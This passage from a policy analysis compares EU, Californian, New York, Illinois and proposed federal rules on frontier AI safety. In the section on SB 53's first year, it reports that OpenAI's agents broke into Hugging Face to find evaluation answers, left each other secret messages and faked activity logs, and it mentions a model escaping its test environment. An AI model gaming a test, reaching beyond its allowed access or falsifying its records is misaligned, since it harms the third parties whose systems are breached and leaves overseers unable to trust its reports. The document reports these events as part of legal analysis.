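| Main supervisor | Mostly national authorities | European Commission |
| Duties start | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement | After the duties start | Since 2 August 2026 |

A product already on the market when the rules start generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, so the delay will have effects even after it ends. An employer could still be buying an unassessed hiring tool in 2029. The rules on familiar harms, which were in the Commission's original proposal, will take effect after the rules on more speculative harms, which legislators added later.

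### Objections and replies

Many critics consider a compute threshold too crude, since a better training method can make a smaller model just as dangerous. The legislators partly accepted this in a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They call the threshold "initial" and want it to change with algorithms and hardware and be used alongside benchmarks. Developers can also rebut the status of a harmless large model, and they have a strong incentive to do so. The Commission can designate a dangerous small model, but this is less reliable because nobody has to notify the Commission about such a model. It has to find the model itself, which again depends on having enough skilled staff.

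The cost to European firms is a more serious objection to the high-risk tier than to the systemic-risk rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause key parts of the Act for two years. The legislators behind the 2026 amendments conceded that delays in preparing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. But training a model at the 10^25 threshold for the systemic-risk rules costs tens of millions, according to the Commission, so most European start-ups will never reach it. The rules apply equally to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

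European firms that build products on American models may even benefit, because they cannot easily test those models. How much they benefit depends on how foreign developers respond. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a developer can give European customers fuller documentation without changing the model, and another that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and would be expensive to vary by market. The second argument seems more likely to hold for measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the first for documentation.

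Other critics think the EU gives speculative risks too much weight. In their review, Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible", but thought regulators should keep investing in evaluations without taking resources from better-established risks. That is reasonable, and the code mostly follows it, since three of its four specified risks could arise without an AI that resists its makers. Fry's concern about deep uncertainty is harder to answer, because a provider that cannot estimate the probability of losing control also cannot show that the risk is acceptable, whatever tiers it sets. It will have to rely on capability tests and a generous safety margin.

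The Act may also give catastrophic risk too little weight. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, although some of the gravest uses of AI would be military. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared EU and Californian incident rules and found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. An agent that briefly escaped its test environment and did no damage might therefore leave no official record, though regulators would learn more from several such cases than from one that ended in disaster.

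The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that the EU can make frontier developers comply at all. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act, that enforcement is politically fragile and that governments without a leading developer would do better to regulate how people deploy AI. The Commission's caution so far is consistent with his view, but four months is too short to judge. A better test will come if the Commission concludes that a popular American model is unsafe and has to decide whether to restrict it.

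## California from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

Many of the AI companies that the EU regulates have their headquarters in California. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) wrote that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill he vetoed would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework but largely lets them decide what goes in it.

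### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on extra data, if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the cost thresholds.

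The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The term also covered other harms of similar severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide whether an attack that killed fifteen people qualified.

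Before training a covered model, a developer under SB 1047 would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have required an independent audit of compliance every year from 2026 and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

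A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. It did not cover published weights that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as it might if a power company relied on the model.

Reasonable care, a standard from negligence law, is the care a sensible person or company would have taken in the same position. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of firms with similarly powerful models. That comparison could have protected a careless developer if its peers were also careless, although no single factor was conclusive.

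The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, there was also a penalty based on the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that took $200 million of computing power:

10% × $200 million = $20 million for a first violation

30% × $200 million = $60 million for a later one

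A developer could therefore have faced a large penalty before any catastrophe had happened.

### The arguments and the veto

ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would turn commitments the large companies had already made into law. He told critics who feared for start-ups that few of them would ever spend $100 million on training a model. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) also reports his view that California had to act because Congress was so slow to regulate technology. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support, judging that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

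Brice (2024) writes in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have set a de facto national standard. The technology industry lobbied hard against it. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, as did eight of California's members of Congress, who called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to Newsom, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The bill still passed the Assembly 49 to 15. Opinion on it crossed the usual political lines. Elon Musk supported the bill and Nancy Pelosi opposed it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

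The risks were "hypothetical" in 2024, but that was a weak objection to SB 1047 because the bill did not assume that models would become dangerous. A developer whose tests found no unreasonable risk could release its model, so if the fears were mistaken, the main burden would have been the testing, paperwork and audits.

Developers who publish their models' weights had a better reason to object. The bill required reasonable care over modified copies as well as the original, and a developer cannot supervise strangers who remove a model's safeguards. A cautious company might have stopped publishing the weights of powerful models, and whether that would have been a loss depends on how dangerous the models were.

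Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone. But he thought a law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the bill's $100 million threshold, but it was also an argument for a broader bill, as the blogger thezvi complained. The veto left models of every size without a rule. Wiener said companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

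Newsom also objected that the bill applied whether or not a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. This objection confuses high-risk uses with catastrophic capabilities, since a model used mostly to draft emails may still be able to help someone make a virus.

His last objection was that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Good evidence would have helped legislators choose thresholds, but nobody can observe a trajectory before it happens. A state that imposes no duties in the meantime is relying on its rules taking effect before dangerous capabilities appear.

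### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of academics would analyse the risks and capabilities of leading models. One of the group's leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June and took no position on particular bills.

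The group faced the evidence dilemma. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that AI changes so quickly that responding early may entrench ineffective rules, while responding late may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Suppose a strict law would cost $2 billion and prevent an accident that would do $50 billion of damage, but legislators don't know whether the chance of the accident is 1 percent or 10 percent:

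1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion of expected damage

10% × $50 billion = $5 billion of expected damage

The law is worth its cost only if the higher figure is right. If a cheap reporting requirement showed which figure is right before an accident happened, legislators could avoid both passing a law that isn't worth its cost and rejecting one that is.

The working group proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state would trust them to design their own safety practices and verify their claims through disclosure, outside assessment, incident reports and information from whistleblowers.

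Like the Asilomar principle of capability caution, this approach rejects acting as if the future were known. Capability caution warns only against confidently assuming an upper limit on AI. The evidence dilemma also includes the opposite error, since a legislature can do damage by acting on a confident forecast of danger. Unlike capability caution, "trust but verify" suggests a next step, collecting the missing evidence. Its weakness is that companies are free to continue their work while the state collects it.

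### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 turned much of this advice into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later training. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would qualify:

(8 × 10^25) + (3 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^26

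Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies met both tests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects its model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

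SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. The company can loosen the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The compliance requirement makes voluntary commitments more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The confidential summaries matter because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

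All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. However, the law's civil penalty applies only to large developers. A laboratory with billions in investment but few sales could train a model as powerful as any of OpenAI's and face no such penalty for failing to report an incident.

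Employers may not punish "covered employees" who warn the authorities, or a manager with power over the matter, about a catastrophic danger or a violation. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But "covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow scope to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

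| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
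| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 0.2 percent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3 percent.

An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter in that it would have introduced independent audits in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Drafts also let the attorney general update the law's definitions. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that in the final version, the Department of Technology only recommends updates each year, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

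### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

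The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent breaks into an electricity network's control system, and 60 people die when hospitals lose power. The developer's tests had shown that the model could carry out such attacks. This incident meets the definition because the harm was foreseeable, exceeded the threshold and came from an unsupervised cyberattack.

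Suppose instead that a hospital chain uses a frontier model to recommend drug doses. Doctors approve each recommendation, but a subtle error kills 200 people before anyone notices. This falls outside the definition, even though more than three times as many people died, because the model made no weapon, did not evade anyone's control, and worked under human supervision. Even without the doctors, an honest mistake would not be murder or assault. EU law might well treat such a system as high-risk because of its medical use.

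SB 53's definition requires that nobody was supervising the model, so the same 60 deaths would probably fall outside it if a criminal had closely directed the attack on the electricity network. SB 1047 would have covered that attack because its definition included models that gave precise instructions for one.

### Where the two bills got their ideas

SB 53 contains unusually clear evidence that its main source was the governor's working group on AI. In the opening findings, the Legislature credits the group with "sound principles" for AI policy and refers to its report when explaining the catastrophic risks the law addresses. The timing also supports this. SB 53 was already before the Legislature when the report came out, and a month later Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that amendments based on the group's recommendations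 would add the transparency requirements.

The Legislature also acknowledges that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers. The companies' promises in Seoul, and Anthropic's policy before them, therefore shaped the law's central duty. But the Legislature did not adopt the strongest Seoul promise, to stop developing a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the threshold.

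Neither the findings of SB 1047 nor the text of SB 53 mentions the Asilomar principles or ACR 215, the Legislature's 2018 resolution endorsing them. The working group said it based its own principles on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. Committee staff quoted newer warnings, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that loss of control could lead to human extinction.

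There is more overlap among people and organisations. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, supported SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored that bill, and Encode, which had joined the institute in a 2023 letter on AI policy, co-sponsored both bills. Musk helped fund the conference and later endorsed SB 1047. Rob Bonta, a co-author of ACR 215, is now the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53. No organisation registered a position on ACR 96, the 2023 resolution, so its record cannot be used to check for overlap.

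This overlap shows that some of the people who worried about catastrophic AI in 2017 later helped promote binding rules. They could have supported the same bills without the Asilomar list, so the overlap doesn't show that the list gave them their ideas.

Similarities in wording are weak evidence that SB 53 drew on the Asilomar principles. The SB 53 findings call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which recalls Asilomar principle 21, but as with the EU's AI Act, the idea is too common to establish a link. The Legislature also came close to capability caution when it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. That finding seems more likely to be a reply to Newsom, who, in vetoing SB 1047, had criticised it for ignoring smaller models.

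### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

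On 10 August a state emergency official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which explains why the incident fell outside them. One category requires none of these and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

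Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The report came too late for the official to use at the hearing. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not deception, so one can reasonably argue that the exception for tests did not apply. Whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is more debatable. The Office of Emergency Services has since maintained that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

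Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) likewise concludes that the law needs better requirements for sharing information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53.

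Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks has led to accusations but little visible enforcement. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The group made a simpler complaint in September. In May, OpenAI had published a framework that called for giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the reports on three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and pointed to the tests under its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, those tests do not assess loss of control.

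If the group is right and each release counts as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and only a lawsuit is likely to settle this. Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

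Her uncertainty points to the law's main weakness. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, had predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The Midas Project could spot the missing tiers because OpenAI's framework and model reports were public, but it could not have learned from them whether a test had been badly run or a safeguard had failed.

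Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it was meant only as a beginning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise describe the law as a "critical first step" that will produce evidence for later policy. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another member of the writing group, also helped produce the 2025 California report, so the group is not entirely detached.

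Even so, the Carnegie study identifies substantial gaps. California needs a stronger evaluation system, must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for recursive self-improvement, the subject of some bills legislators introduced in December 2026. The public will also have to wait for much of the evidence the law was supposed to generate, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York and Illinois have already followed California's model, and Illinois also requires independent audits.

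## New York, Illinois and the proposals in Congress

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025 that was much stricter than SB 53, which California enacted three months later. By March 2026, New York had replaced most of its bill with California's text. Illinois started from the same text and added yearly independent audits. In Congress, the main House bill would go further than any of the three states, but it would also stop states from making rules of this kind.

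### How New York's RAISE Act changed

The first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, resembled SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that this version applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. A developer needed a written safety protocol before releasing such a model. The New York State Senate text called for tests of whether people could misuse or modify the model, combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

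Developers also had to review their safety practices every year and report incidents within 72 hours. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft also required an outside auditor, but legislators dropped that requirement.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it under an agreement that legislators would amend it, as New York governors can do. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

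The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. It removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the $100 million cost threshold. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The final law requires less of developers than the original did, but it covers smaller disasters because New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

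New York kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, whereas California normally allows 15 days. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk adds that this office shares enforcement with the attorney general and can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own. In California, only the legislature can change the law's definitions, so New York can probably adapt faster if models turn out to be more capable than its legislators expected.

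The New York State Senate text's statement of intent calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This wording almost certainly comes from California's SB 53, which New York was openly copying and which has the same phrase in its findings. The similarity to Asilomar principle 21 is therefore not good evidence that New York drew on that principle directly.

### What an auditor in Illinois will check

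Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

Unlike California's endorsement of the Asilomar principles, this law imposes costs on companies. It was still fairly easy to vote for because it covers only a handful of developers, most of them based in California, and two other large states had already adopted nearly the same duties.

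In Illinois, large developers must publish a framework and send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

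The main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to check whether they have complied with the law and with their own safety frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, because the state no longer relies only on documents the developers have written.

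Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that lets novices complete more than half the steps. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests, recorded the results accurately and withheld any model that exceeded the limit, but does not have to decide whether half is a sensible limit or whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability. A company could therefore pass its audit perfectly and still release a dangerous model. It could also fail for skipping a test it had promised, even if the model was harmless.

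Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which makes them sound broader than they are. Auditors could still catch a good deal, because they can see whether a company did the work behind its published reports, which a watchdog such as the Midas Project cannot. But a vague framework is easier to comply with, so the audit adds to the incentive, already present in California, to promise less.

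| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
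| Outside verification | Not required | Not required | Yearly compliance audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. It would also have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers.

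The draft satisfied few people beyond the members who released it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates opposed it and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

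In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill from the same project, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte had co-authored ACR 215, California's 2018 endorsement of the Asilomar principles. This is one of the few direct personal links between the principles and a bill on catastrophic risk. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention the principles, and much of its wording closely follows SB 53, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

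The bill sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations by their revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The $50 million revenue threshold is low enough to cover many well-funded laboratories that the state laws mostly exempt, though a laboratory with almost no sales would still avoid the heavier duties.

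Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, which would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months. In the biological weapons example, the organisation could say that half the steps is too generous a limit. The developer would have to answer any recommendations within fourteen days, but the bill leaves to later regulations the question of when a correction becomes mandatory.

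The standard for "adequate" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. No other American law or bill discussed so far comes as close to the "expected impact" in Asilomar principle 21. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, and will probably save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research:

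0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The model would pass, at least if only lives mattered, but someone who acted on the worst case would reject it. Principle 21 might also require more of the developer, because a risk of 1,000 expected deaths justifies further effort to reduce it even when the benefits are larger. In practice, an assessor will seldom have a figure for either the risk or the benefits, so much of the decision will depend on judgement.

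The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. This would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's mandatory reporting rules did not. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, called a model's escape from its test environment that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

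The bill departs from capability caution by letting officials raise its compute and financial thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Officials would have to consider advances in algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The drafters have in effect assumed that no model below 10^26 operations will need these rules. If they are wrong, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

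The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate framework. She is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair when Democrats take control in January, so the framework may matter more in the next Congress.

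### The 50-casualty trigger

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final one could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would extend to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distillation.

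Anthropic has pitched a similar power to members of Congress. Politico obtained the confidential draft bill in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the story. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

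The company confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. The draft was a lobbying proposal, not a bill before Congress. It overlaps considerably with the FRONTIER Act, but both follow SB 53, so the shared numbers don't show that either influenced the other.

According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics of the numbers complained that technology companies would dictate acceptable body counts. Wilkins (2026) objected in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* that the scheme would give AI laboratories significant discretion.

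The complaint about body counts is partly a misunderstanding, because the trigger is a risk of 50 casualties, and the government could act before anyone died. Liability and criminal law would still apply to a model that threatened 40 people. Any emergency power to ban a product needs some limit, or officials could use it against a company they disliked. A court can check a figure written into law more easily than a phrase such as "serious harm".

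But a number for the size of the harm says nothing about its probability. Compare a model with a one in ten chance of injuring 40 people and a model with a one in a thousand chance of injuring 60:

0.1 × 40 = 4 expected casualties

0.001 × 60 = 0.06 expected casualties

The first model deserves far more attention under principle 21, but only the second could qualify under the trigger, if an official considered its risk foreseeable and imminent. The threshold works fairly well for very large disasters but poorly for those close to the cutoff.

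Critics have a stronger case against the requirement that a risk be imminent. A model might be able to guide an amateur through making a virus months before anyone tries. If officials concluded that the danger was not yet imminent, they could not act until someone was close to using it. By then the developer might have published the weights, which no order could recall. Earlier duties, such as testing and independent assessment, are meant to catch the danger before then, but whether they would depends on how good the tests are.

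The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which leaves unclear whether a dangerous capability alone meets that definition. If legislators want the government to act before an attack is under way, they could broaden the definition to include such a capability explicitly.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act would use it to bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, the central subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws on fraud or civil rights. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue under the federal law.

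The June draft's ban on state laws would have expired after three years, but the FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date. The word "new" leaves it slightly unclear whether the Act's ban also covers the three current state laws. Its drafters probably meant it to, because the bill says states may not "adopt or enforce" such obligations, and "enforce" normally refers to laws that already exist.

Supporters argue that developers need one clear standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wants to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". There is also a democratic argument for a national rule, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so California's legislature can end up setting policy for people who have no vote there. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories needed to assess some of the gravest risks. Illinois accepted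 similar reasoning on a smaller scale. SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state and overrides local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general because the three state laws share their main definitions and thresholds. A developer that reported every incident within 72 hours and passed the Illinois audit would meet most of the requirements of all three. The argument would be stronger if more states passed laws that differed, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) already describe an emerging patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

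Opponents also fear that Congress will remove state protections without putting much in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill that had no comparable federal safeguards. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were trying again by that November. The FRONTIER Act is much better than the moratorium because its duties are stricter than any that a state has passed. But it gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks, while its preemption clause has no delayed start, so there might be some months when neither state nor federal rules on frameworks apply.

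Preempting state law permanently would also make it harder to respond to surprises. If a model below the federal threshold proved dangerous, states could not add disclosure or audit duties, and federal officials could not lower the threshold. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this, though developers would lose the uniform standard they want. A reasonable compromise would be a federal rule with an expiry date and a threshold officials could raise or lower.

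### The president's position

President Donald Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. New York still enacted the RAISE Act soon afterwards. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

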